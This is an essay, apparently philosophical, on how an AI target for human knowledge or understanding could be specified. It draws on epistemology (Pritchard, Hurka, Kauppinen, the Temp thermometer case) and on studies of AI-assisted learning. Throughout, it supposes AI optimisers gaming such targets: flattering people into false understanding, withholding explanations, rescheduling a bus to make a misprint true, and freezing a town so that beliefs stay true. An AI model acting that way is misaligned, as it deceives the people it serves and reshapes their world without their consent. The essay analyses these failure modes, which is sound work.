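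The case of a man whose friends secretly despise him is also a problem for the theory. If a neighbour tells him the truth, he learns one fact on somebody else's word, and the fact is not about biology or physics. Many people would say he is better off for no longer being deceived, even if he is miserable. Kauppinen could count a grasp of one's own life as fundamental enough, but this doesn't obviously follow from either of his accounts of "fundamental".

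### A house fire and an achievement

Pritchard, who compared inquiry to mapmaking, also prefers understanding to knowledge, for a different reason. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, retells Pritchard's example of a man whose house has burned down. A reliable fire chief tells the man that faulty wiring caused the fire. The man now knows the cause, but if he can't see how faulty wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

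Pritchard calls a success an achievement when it comes from a person's own ability, and he thinks achievements are good in themselves. Knowledge often isn't an achievement, as when the householder's true belief owes more to the fire chief than to him. Pritchard thinks understanding is always an achievement. If the householder works out that a damaged wire got hot and set fire to the beam beside it, he deserves the credit.

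Daniel Whiting objected in *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (2012) that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. This seems right. If the fire chief added a sentence about hot wires and dry timber, most adults would see the connection at once, with no more effort than it took to hear that the wiring was faulty. Pritchard says the achievements he has in mind involve overcoming a serious obstacle or using a high level of ability. The householder can understand why his house burned down without doing either.

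Pritchard's view has another problem as a target. If obstacles add value, an assistant could raise its score by being unhelpful. It could leave out the sentence about dry timber, or give a student a proof with the pages in the wrong order. The cryptic AI proofs that Cohn complains about would score higher for being cryptic. Pritchard could answer that a high level of ability is enough without an obstacle, but easy explanations would still add nothing to the score, and good teachers often give easy explanations.

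Kauppinen avoids the problem by separating understanding from achievement. In his theory, the two have opposite directions of fit and different standards of success, so an easy explanation can be as good as a hard one. He still requires the person to be competent, which rules out lucky guesses.

Grimm also discusses Linda Zagzebski's suggestion that understanding is special because people can tell by introspection when they have it. Critics have replied that people once wrongly thought they understood how black bile caused melancholy. If confidence is a poor guide to understanding, asking people whether they understand isn't a reliable way to measure progress toward a target.

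### Whether understanding is just knowledge

Hurka thinks it is a mistake to set understanding against knowledge. He sees understanding as knowledge whose parts are well connected, so someone who values it highly is still valuing knowledge. Grimm traces a similar view, that to understand something is to know its causes, back to Aristotle. If that view is right, Grimm says, asking why understanding is better than knowledge makes no more sense than asking why jogging is better than exercise.

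The house fire fits Hurka's view well. The householder doesn't know that a damaged wire can overheat, or that dry timber catches fire at the temperature the wire reaches. Once he knows those things and how they are connected, he seems to have nothing left to understand about the fire.

Physics lessons fit it less well. Newton's second law is that force equals mass times acceleration. Grimm cites Philip Kitcher's observation that some students do well on a test when they have to recite such a law and badly when they have to apply it. Hurka can say that these students lack some knowledge, such as how the law applies to a trolley on a slope. But a teacher could tell them about the trolley and find them stuck again when the next question was about a lift. They would have to learn an endless number of facts one at a time. They seem to lack an ability, like that of the person who understands car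 engines, and asking new questions is a better way to test for it than counting what someone knows.

Hurka also gives some credit for knowing an isolated truth, such as merely having heard that the Riemann hypothesis is true, while Kauppinen gives none. The reaction in November offers Hurka some support. A week after the announcement, Yates called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics, although hardly anyone could have understood it. But some of the excitement was about AI, and some was about what mathematicians could now prove with the theorem.

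### Explanations that are false but work

If the goal is understanding, it matters whether a person can understand something by means of a falsehood. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), says that a person can be wrong about a few minor details, but most of what they believe about the subject, including everything central to it, has to be true. The biologist can still understand the pond if she gets the name of one insect wrong, but not if she is wrong about why the oxygen runs low.

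Catherine Elgin argues in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007) that this is too strict for science. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. These assumptions are central to the model, though they aren't true of any gas. Elgin also thinks that a child who believes humans descended from apes understands something about evolution, even though biologists would say that humans and today's apes share an ancestor. She allows such falsehoods when they are close enough to the truth for the purpose and reveal something real.

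A defender of Kvanvig can reply that physicists believe only that gases behave almost as if their molecules took up no space under ordinary conditions. That belief is correct, and physicists know roughly where the model stops working. At 500 times normal pressure, for example, it underestimates the volume of air by about a quarter. This reply works well for physicists but less well for the child, who believes something false and still has a better understanding than a child who has never heard of evolution.

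The danger of a knowledge target is that a false model may be much easier to teach than the truth. In the 1930s, for example, Harald Cramér suggested treating the primes as if they were random, with each number t having a probability of 1/ln t of being prime. In this model, the number of primes up to x would typically differ from the expected number by an amount on the order of √x, much as the Riemann hypothesis implies for the actual primes. A reader can follow this in ten minutes and come away feeling that the hypothesis makes sense.

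But whether a number is prime isn't a matter of chance, and the model treats even numbers like odd ones. It predicts more than 6,000 pairs of consecutive numbers below one million that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because every later pair includes an even number greater than 2.

Mathematicians find the model useful because they know about faults like this and can correct for many of them. An assistant with a looser target could teach the model without mentioning its faults. Its users would have a simple idea that explains many facts about primes, and they would do well on a quiz if the assistant also chose the questions. Elgin could say that the model is not close enough to the truth for someone who wants to know about consecutive primes. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide what people want the model for, and how much error they can accept, before a score can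 distinguish a helpful simplification from a misleading one.

### The unplugged dryer

Even true understanding can be trivial. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* (2014), give the example of understanding why an unplugged dryer isn't working. Someone who understands this has grasped a real dependence. She can say what would happen if she plugged the dryer in, and she could apply the same idea to a toaster. Grimm similarly doubts that understanding why a feather fell one way and not the other is worth more than knowing that God exists, supposing that God does.

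A target that counts separate pieces of understanding would therefore be as easy to game as one that counts truths. The assistant could return to the woman who knows the number of blades of grass on each of forty lawns and tell her that the lawn at number 3 has more blades than the lawn at number 5 because it is bigger. If size explains the differences throughout the street, the assistant could give her 780 correct explanations, one for each pair of lawns.

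Carter and Gordon think the valuable kind of understanding is what philosophers call objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole subject, such as particle physics, and not just why one thing happened. This would stop the assistant from scoring a point for each pair of lawns. But whole subjects can be trivial too. Someone could thoroughly understand the imaginary tax code, or a discontinued bus timetable, including why the number 9 always waited for the number 14 and what would have happened if it hadn't.

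Kauppinen's requirement that the subject be fundamental enough is meant for cases like these, but his two ways of being fundamental can rank subjects differently. Particle physics is more fundamental than biology in that truths about cells hold in virtue of truths about particles. But most people could explain far more of what they come across after a year of biology than after a year of particle physics. A target based only on the first way would have everybody study particle physics. A target based on explaining more would require counting the truths each subject can explain, and an optimiser could generate any number of those from a long row of dominoes.

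STOC's organisers have no formula for this either. They ask authors to explain in the video why their problem is relevant and their results are interesting, and leave the judgement to reviewers who know the field. Those reviewers would presumably reject a flawless theory of an abandoned bus timetable. An optimiser with the goal of getting it accepted would work on the explanation of why the theory is interesting, and the rules allow AI to help with that.

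## Experiments in which people think they understand more than they do

A designer who wants people to understand things, not merely hold true beliefs, still has to measure understanding. The easiest way is to ask people how well they understand something, but psychologists have known for more than twenty years that people often misjudge this.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a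 step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that it wasn't just general modesty after a hard writing task. People can easily check whether they know a capital by saying it to themselves, but hardly anyone runs through the whole mechanism of a zip before deciding that they understand it.

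*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reason why people overestimate their understanding. "How does this work?" can mean either "How do I use it?" or "What do the parts do?", and someone who can use a tin opener may answer the first, easier question without noticing.

An optimiser with a target based on self-ratings would therefore never ask people to explain anything. A designer could respond by scoring how closely people's ratings match their performance. But someone who knows nothing about zips and gives herself the lowest rating would score perfectly, so an optimiser could do well by persuading people that they understand nothing.

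### Advice about a vegetable garden

Chatbots give people polished explanations on request, which might make the illusion worse. Shiri Melumad writes in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) that this can feel like effortless learning. She and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from chatbots with learning from ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published as *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*.

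*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several such experiments by Melumad and Yun. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the topic from either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote their advice. In the second, 1,979 people saw the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third compared Google's search results with its AI summaries. People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less original advice, which recipients were less likely to adopt.

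They conclude that summaries lead to shallower knowledge because readers no longer have to find and combine sources themselves. If so, the participants judged their own learning quite accurately, since those who used summaries also reported learning fewer new things.

The advice is weaker evidence of what people knew, because those who had read summaries also put less thought and time into writing it, and their pay didn't depend on its quality. Someone may write three lines about tomatoes because she knows little about them or because she wants to finish. Asking both groups the same questions about gardening would help separate the two explanations.

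*Search or Chat?* (2026) compared people who used a chatbot to learn about debated topics with people who used a search engine. Their average ratings of their own learning were almost the same, at 3.85 and 3.88, so self-reports don't always favour web search.

### Knowing more without feeling it

To find out whether people can tell how much they have learned, researchers have to measure both how much people think they have learned and how much they actually have. Few do, at least in language teaching. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviews research from 2016 to 2026, including 56 studies from after the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all of those 56 looked at how learners manage their own learning, usually by asking them. Only one study in the review measured how accurately learners judged themselves.

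In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then rated their own knowledge and took a short test without AI. About a week later, the students took a longer, unannounced test.

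| Measure | Average without AI | Estimated effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge, same day (0 to 10) | 4.79 | −0.10 |
| Test score, same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points |
| Self-rated knowledge, a week later (0 to 10) | 3.83 | +0.22 |
| Test score, a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points |

The same-day gain in test scores was 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Yet students with access to AI didn't rate their knowledge any higher than the others did, so a target based on ratings would have missed the benefit.

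The gain may be smaller than it looks, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them. Nobody broke the rules a week later, when the gain was 0.21 standard deviations. But if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

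These students also underestimated their own scores. After the second test, both groups guessed that they had got about 37% or 38% of the questions right, when the average was 51.2%. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have added 25.5 points to their scores, more than six times the estimated effect.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in the admission test for American law schools. In the first study, help from a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about four points. Since they had the model's help while answering, their scores don't show how much of the logic they understood themselves.

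*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that prompted users to explain its answers in their own words, one that raised counterarguments, and one that gave hints. In one task, 85 participants each used one of the four until they felt they understood an academic concept. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average, and their written answers earned an average grade of 1.90 out of 3. Those prompted to explain the answers rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but earned a higher average grade of 2.36.

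With only about 21 people in each group, the differences in grades on that task could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer for a puzzle about coins and a balance, where users of the hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than users of the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other versions offered, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than a book.

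### When the help stops

An AI assistant can improve students' work without teaching them much, so a school that judges learning by their work rather than by how much they feel they understand can still overestimate it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' performance in practice sessions by 48%, but on an exam without AI, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had access.

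*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. Participants with an AI assistant could type "answer?" and get a solution. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the harm to unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations across several trials with 1,222 people, and reports that the harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

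Similarly, in the Middlebury study, students who had AI do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote unaided, their essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below. Only 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people, worked this way, and they may have differed from the rest to begin with. Experiments that steer people towards one way of using AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, encouraging learners to work with the AI instead of handing it the task raised later test scores.

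AI doesn't seem to reduce learning in general. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students, and finds a gain of 0.53. But its evidence is very uncertain, and the results vary so much that a new trial could plausibly find a substantial loss.

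A target based on work people do with an assistant's help would give the assistant credit for work it did for them. Testing people without help avoids this, and delaying the test reduces the credit for things they soon forget.

### A feeling that ends inquiry

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that the feeling of understanding can mislead people about how much they understand and also lead them to stop investigating. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a rough way to decide when to stop. They keep looking while they are confused and move on when a subject starts to feel clear. This is usually sensible because real understanding tends to bring that feeling. But someone who wants to avoid scrutiny can produce the feeling without the understanding, and people will then stop asking questions when they should continue.

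Nguyen compares this to the taste for sweet food, which was useful when such food was scarce but became a liability once companies learned to make sweet food with little nutritional value.

One of his two main examples is the conspiracy theory. Believers can use it to quickly explain almost any event, including the denials of the supposed conspirators, and can easily pass the explanation on to others. People who understand a subject can do the same, so the believers feel that they understand politics. The other is the bureaucratic measure, such as a student's grade average. It reduces a complicated matter to a number that is easy to compare, and people stop asking what it leaves out. A ministry watching a national score for understanding rise might also stop asking what the score leaves out.

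If developers rewarded an AI system for satisfying users, it could produce false clarity without anyone intending it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that smooth conversation and immediate answers may raise students' ratings of an AI tutor while removing the struggle they learn from. That argument relies mainly on earlier research on how students misjudge their learning. More direct evidence comes from *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, in which students became more confident after using ChatGPT even when some of its advice was wrong. They accepted much of the wrong advice, though students whom the researchers had prompted to reflect accepted less of it.

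Nguyen suggests becoming suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, much as people learn to be suspicious of food that tastes too good. Such suspicion is a useful reason to check an idea, but good teachers are also clear, and a student who distrusted every clear explanation would learn very little.

Scientists may also overestimate their understanding. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI could help scientists produce more while understanding less. A scientist with a model that predicts well may think she understands what it predicts, which is a version of the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett add an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their AI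 tools can test. They also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists forget that a tool reflects its training data and the people who made it. They explain how these mistakes could arise but don't measure how often scientists make them.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, disputes the idea that scientists generally think they understand more than they do. He says that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that a scientist who treats hers as provisional isn't deceived about it. He recommends formal models and preregistration (recording hypotheses and plans before seeing the data). Both make it harder to mistake a vague explanation for a precise one.

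### Questions that nobody has rehearsed

Ordinary learners can make predictions too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour. The participants felt they understood the system, but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

A toilet cistern shows why new cases are a good test of understanding. When somebody flushes, the water level falls and a float falls with it, which opens a valve. Fresh water comes in, the float rises, and the valve closes. A person could memorise those two sentences and still be unable to work out what happens in a new case. If the float has a hole in it, it fills with water and no longer rises, so the valve stays open and water keeps running into the overflow. If someone puts a brick in the cistern, the water still reaches the same level, but each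 flush uses less water.

As with the car engine, someone who has only memorised the description probably couldn't work out either result, however confident they feel. It would also be hard to prepare an answer to every possible question. A machine with ten parts, each either working or broken, has 1,024 possible combinations, not counting changes such as adding a brick. When the questions could be about any of these, the easiest way to prepare is often to understand the machine.

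That protection disappears once the questions are known. Suppose an exam board always picks from the same 200 questions about cisterns. If each answer takes two minutes to memorise, a student can learn them all in under seven hours, and an assistant with the list would have no reason to explain the float. A related problem is that people may do better on a repeated claim simply because it is familiar, so *Althea* (2026), a study of AI tools for checking facts, tested participants on new claims as well as repeated ones in its second round.

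Keeping the questions secret helps, but examiners tend to repeat the same kinds of questions. If the question about the float is always about a hole, coaches will start teaching people how to answer questions about holes. Contractor and Reyes could surprise their students with a second test, but if a ministry tests people every year, they will soon learn what to expect.

An in-person explanation is harder for students to prepare for, because the examiner can follow up on whatever they say. It also costs more, and somebody has to judge the answers. If a language model does the marking, students can learn phrases that earn higher marks. Researchers have already found this weakness in automatic checks of summaries.

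### Wrong and sure of it

If a target counts only what people understand, someone who knows nothing about a subject and someone who wrongly thinks she understands it both score zero. Kauppinen argues that the second person may be worse off, even if her mistake does no practical harm.

Kauppinen distinguishes lacking something good from having something bad. In his view, someone who has never wondered how the universe began lacks something good, but she hasn't failed at anything, and her ignorance isn't bad for her in itself. But someone who reasons badly about a subject and doesn't come to understand it has failed by the standards of reasoning, and this does make her life go worse. His example is a person who tries to work out whether the actor Michael Douglas was born before or after his father, and can't. Getting the wrong answer and feeling sure of it would be worse still, because that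 is further from the aim of reasoning than admitting that one doesn't know.

Kauppinen notes that list theorists disagree about how bad false beliefs are for people. Shelly Kagan thinks they are bad, especially when they are unjustified. Hurka thinks a justified false belief is no worse than having no belief on the subject.

Under Kauppinen's view, a target could deduct points for some illusions, which would make it less attractive to flatter people into thinking they understand. But he is lenient towards people who reason well and are unlucky. He imagines a physicist who has excellent reason to trust her instruments, but they produce random but plausible results that lead her to a deeply mistaken hypothesis. He regards this as a partial success and doesn't think it is bad for her in itself.

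That seems fair to the physicist, but it leaves the same loophole for forged evidence as Hurka's credit for justified false beliefs. If a cult leader gives a child a library of carefully forged books and she reasons well from them, her false picture of the world wouldn't be bad for her in itself either, though many people would think her worse off than a child who had never studied the subject.

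## A thermometer made accurate by changing the room

The physicist with faulty instruments ends up with false beliefs even though she reasons well. Someone could prevent this by repairing the instruments, or by leaving them faulty and secretly rearranging the laboratory after each reading to match what she wrote down. Her beliefs would then be true, and she would still have excellent reasons for them. Philosophers discuss a simpler case, in which the instrument is a thermometer.

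### The helper at the thermostat

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp who checks how warm his room is by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its readings go up and down at random. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the temperature match the reading. Temp has no reason to suspect any of this.

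Temp is always right, whereas an ordinary thermometer accurate to within half a degree would leave him slightly wrong most of the time. If he were scored on the accuracy of his beliefs, he would therefore score higher with the broken thermometer, as long as the helper came with it. Yet it seems clear that Temp doesn't know the temperature.

It is surprisingly hard to say why. When a true belief falls short of knowledge, the usual explanation is luck, as with the traveller who trusted the signpost. One popular way to exclude luck is the safety principle, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A belief can be very probable without meeting this condition. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery is almost certainly right to think it lost, but she doesn't know this until she hears the result, because very little would have had to be different for her to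 win. A man who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats does know, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement, provided no snag in the chute could easily have caught it.

Temp's beliefs are safe, because if the reading had been 17 degrees, the helper would have cooled the room to 17 and Temp would still have been right. Pritchard concludes that the beliefs have "the wrong direction of fit with the facts". The helper changes the room to match the thermometer, when the reading should depend on the room's temperature. He argues that no principle like safety could detect this. Such principles concern whether belief and fact would match in a range of possible situations, and the two can match perfectly regardless of which is adjusted to fit the other.

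Pritchard therefore adds a requirement that the person's success come from their own cognitive ability. He thinks Temp fails it, since the helper is responsible for his being right. But reading a thermometer takes eyesight and a little training, and Temp does it well. Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard’s anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with an earlier critic, Christoph Kelp, that Pritchard's own theory ought to credit Temp with knowledge. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the added requirement fails to guarantee the direction of fit it was meant to secure. These criticisms also matter to a designer, because people can use their abilities well on instruments that somebody else is making accurate.

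### The fact has to explain the evidence

In the first of his Oxford lectures, Hurka makes the direction of fit part of his account of knowledge. On his view, a justified belief is knowledge only if what makes it true also helps explain why the person is justified in holding it, usually by explaining her evidence. When someone sees a sheep in a field, the sheep causes the experience that is her evidence. In Temp's room, the reading explains the temperature rather than the other way around.

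Hurka calls this an outside-in condition, because the explanation runs from the world to the mind. For achievement, he thinks it should run the other way, so an archer's competence has to explain why her arrow hit the target.

Hurka tells Temp's story with an angel as the helper, then compares it with a story about a demon. The demon wants someone to believe that the room is at 20 degrees. If it were at any other temperature, the demon would change the thermometer to read 20, but the room is already at 20, so he leaves the thermometer alone. The person's belief isn't safe, because it would have been false if the room had been slightly warmer. According to Hurka, people still say that she knows the temperature, and his condition explains why, since the warmth of the room caused the reading.

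The condition also distinguishes between cases with the same odds. Hurka's lottery has 1,000 tickets, and 999 out of 1,000 bags dropped down his rubbish chute reach the ground, so the belief that the ticket lost and the belief that the bag landed each have a probability of 0.999. But the man at the chute saw himself drop the bag, which caused it to reach the ground, whereas the ticket-holder's evidence has no connection with the draw that made her ticket lose.

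The bag's arrival doesn't cause the man's evidence, since he dropped the bag before it arrived. For cases like this, Hurka allows the fact and the evidence to have a common cause. Someone who watches a farmer leading a sheep towards a field can know the sheep will be there later, because the farmer's walk causes both what she sees now and where the sheep ends up.

Under this allowance, Temp almost counts as knowing the temperature. The reading of 23 causes his experience of seeing it and also, through the helper, causes the room to be at 23 degrees, so his evidence and the fact do seem to have a common cause. Hurka adds a further condition that excludes him, based on another example. Somebody sees a white, furry sheepdog and takes it for a sheep. The dog is there because it followed a real sheep, which is hidden behind it, so the sheep does help to explain her evidence, though not in the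 way she assumes. Hurka therefore suggests that a person's assumption about how the fact and the evidence are connected, however rough, must be true and justified. Temp fails this condition because he wrongly assumes that the warmth of the room moves the thermometer.

But if the helper came out of hiding and explained the arrangement, Temp's assumption would be true, and it would be hard to deny that he knows the temperature when he looks at the thermometer. He would be much like someone who reads the setting on a reliable thermostat. Similarly, a library catalogue assigns each book a place, the librarians put the book back there whenever somebody moves it, and readers who consult the catalogue know where the book is. So people can know a fact even when somebody has changed it to fit a record.

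### The spoiled lover

Adam Morton, in *Accomplishment*, doubts that anyone can specify direction of fit independently of the things it is supposed to explain. He imagines a spoiled and capricious person whose lover makes all her expectations come true. If she is sure that they will be in Bali next Christmas, the lover makes sure they are. Her belief causes the fact, but it is still a belief, not a desire. She can even expect something she dreads, such as her lover no longer caring for her a year from now.

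Causal order is therefore an unreliable guide to direction of fit. The match itself doesn't show the direction either, because it is symmetrical. If a shopper's list includes butter and his basket contains margarine, we can't tell which is wrong without knowing whether the list is a plan or a record of what he bought. Morton thinks we can clarify direction of fit by asking what a person's project is. Someone trying to form beliefs has failed if the beliefs turn out false. But this relies on a notion of success in inquiry, which is close to what direction of fit was meant to explain.

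The objection works well against treating direction of fit as the foundation of a theory of knowledge. It does less damage to Hurka's condition, which he can state without the phrase "direction of fit". Suppose the beloved expects a trip to Bali only because she is in the mood for it. She has no evidence, so it seems right that she doesn't know they are going. Now suppose she has noticed that her last twenty expectations all came true, and has worked out that her lover's devotion explains this. His devotion also explains the coming trip, so it seems right that she can know they are going, although her belief helps to make itself true.

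Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, go further and argue that knowledge and action each involve both directions. A ballroom dancer who leads has to respond to what her partner can do, and a person who wants to know something is trying to change herself, who is part of the world. Inquirers also change the things they study. A chemist learns more by purifying a sample before testing it. A rule against making any change to the world would forbid most experiments.

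### Moving the bus

Suppose a town lets an AI system run its buses, streets and planning office, and tells it to make the residents' beliefs true. Because of a misprint in the local paper, most of them think the last bus leaves at 11:15, when it leaves at 10:45. The AI could write to everybody with the correct time, but it is easier to reschedule the bus for 11:15. The misprint then becomes true because people believed it, much as a rumour of a petrol shortage can cause one.

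Under Hurka's conditions, the residents don't yet know when the last bus leaves. It leaves at 11:15 because they believed a misprint, but they assume the paper got the time from the bus company. A designer would want the conditions to give this result.

However, denying that something is knowledge may not be enough to discourage an AI from producing it. Hurka thinks justification and truth each have some value on their own, and that connecting them adds more. To illustrate how a whole can be worth more than its parts, he imagines two goods worth five units each when separate and 15 together when connected. If we borrow those figures, a resident with a justified false belief about the bus has five units. Changing the timetable to match her belief brings her to ten, and telling her the real time brings her to 15. Changing the timetable therefore achieves half the possible gain, and the AI gets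 more for its money that way if writing to everybody costs more than twice as much.

Hurka doesn't decide how much the connection adds in the case of knowledge. If it were worth only one unit, moving the bus would give five-sixths of the gain. A designer could avoid this by giving credit only for complete knowledge and none for truth alone, but this would ignore goods that Hurka thinks are real.

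Even then, the AI would soon get its credit. Anyone at the stop that night will see the bus leave at 11:15, and the bus will cause that experience in the way she assumes. After a few nights, she will know when it leaves. The AI could speed this up by sending everybody a photograph of the new timetable. Similarly, the assistant that paid a woman to close her shop on Mondays could walk her brother past the locked door, and he would then know that it was closed. The condition excludes beliefs that happen to match altered facts, but not knowledge people acquire after the change.

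### A town where nothing moves

An AI could also keep people's beliefs true by stopping the facts from changing. Suppose a resident has 1,000 true, well-founded beliefs about her town, and each year 5% of those still true become false. After ten years without any news, about 599 would still be true. If the AI refuses every application to open, close, move or rename anything, all 1,000 stay true without anyone telling her anything.

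She believes, for example, that the post office is on Mill Street, where she saw it ten years ago. Its location then caused her experience and, since nothing has moved it, also explains why it is there now. That makes it a common cause, like the farmer's walk. She assumes that the post office hasn't moved, and she is right. She therefore seems to satisfy both of Hurka's conditions, even though the post office would have moved to Station Road years ago if the AI had allowed it.

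A clumsier AI might let the post office move and later bring it back. Hurka's second condition would exclude that. He describes a sheep stolen from a farmer by thieves who then get lost and take it to the same field the farmer was going to. Someone who saw the farmer earlier is right about where the sheep is but wrong about how it got there. An AI that prevents the move creates no such detour.

People often know things because somebody is preventing change. A visitor who saw a painting in a museum last year may know where it hangs today, even if a guard has since stopped a thief from taking it. One could try to exclude prevention as well, by saying that the resident assumes nobody has interfered, but it would be strange if past visitors no longer knew where the painting hangs because the guard had stopped the thief.

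So perhaps the resident of the frozen town does have the good that the target was meant to track, since she knows more than someone who falls behind as the town changes. But she has learned nothing since the AI took over, and there has been less to learn. In an ordinary decade, she could have found out about some 400 changes and perhaps understood why they happened. If the target counts only how many of her beliefs are still knowledge, it gives the AI no reason to treat the absence of those changes as a loss.

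### Making the world easier to understand

An AI could also simplify the world and then teach people about it honestly. The biologists near Toronto needed patience to find out how the temperature of a pond affects several species of turtle. If an AI replaced the pond with a concrete tank containing one species, a heater and a measured supply of food, students could learn most of what there was to know about it in one term. They would make their own observations, and the turtles would cause those observations in the way the students thought.

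None of the repairs so far rules this out. A few principles explain nearly everything in the tank, so the students' knowledge isn't a collection of unrelated facts. They would also do well on questions that nobody had rehearsed, such as what would happen if the heater failed. Kauppinen complains that subjects like the imaginary tax code explain nothing outside themselves, but this has less force here because the same biology applies to other turtles. Treanor's measure of similarity doesn't help either, because an AI can increase the similarity between the world and people's picture of it by making the world as simple as the picture.

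One tank in a laboratory is a sensible teaching aid, and students can look at a real pond afterwards. Simplification becomes a problem when the simplified version replaces the original everywhere.

### The German forests

Something like this happened to many of Germany's forests, though the people responsible wanted timber and revenue more than knowledge. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, tells the story in *Seeing Like a State* (2020), first published in 1998.

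In the late eighteenth century, officials in the German states worried that they were running out of wood and wanted to know how much their forests could supply each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made an early attempt at a precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a carefully surveyed plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and hammered one of the right colour into each tree they passed. They then worked out the number of trees of each size by subtracting the nails they had left from the nails they had started with. An assistant who set out with 500 red nails and came back with 180 had marked 320 trees of that size. Foresters then used the plot to estimate the timber in the whole forest.

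Mathematicians worked out how much usable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained, starting from the volume of a cone, πr²h/3. A cone 30 metres high and 40 centimetres across at the base has a volume of about 1.26 cubic metres. They checked their figures against real trees and produced tables arranged by size and age. The standard tree was an abstraction, but at this stage the foresters were still fitting their figures to the forest.

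The foresters then began to change the forest to match their figures. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to just one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Scott quotes the historian Henry Lowood, who says that these practices eventually turned the *Normalbaum* "from abstraction to reality". In the extreme case, a forester could learn what was in the forest from the maps and tables in his office.

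The foresters' knowledge was genuine by Hurka's standard. Real spruces caused their measurements, and the foresters knew how. They could also learn things that had been hard to learn in a mixed wood, where a tree might grow quickly because of its age, its species, its neighbours or the soil. When all the trees were of one age and species, foresters could test the effects of fertiliser or weeding much more easily. Scott calls this uniform wood the closest thing to a forest laboratory one could imagine at the time.

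In the process, much of what people knew about the woods stopped being applicable. Scott quotes an old encyclopaedia entry on the elm, whose timber was used for pumps, coffins and ships' planks below the waterline, and whose leaves fed cattle when hay was expensive. A villager who knew all this still knew it after the foresters had replaced the elms with spruce, but it no longer helped her understand the woods where she lived. She also lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old woods had supplied.

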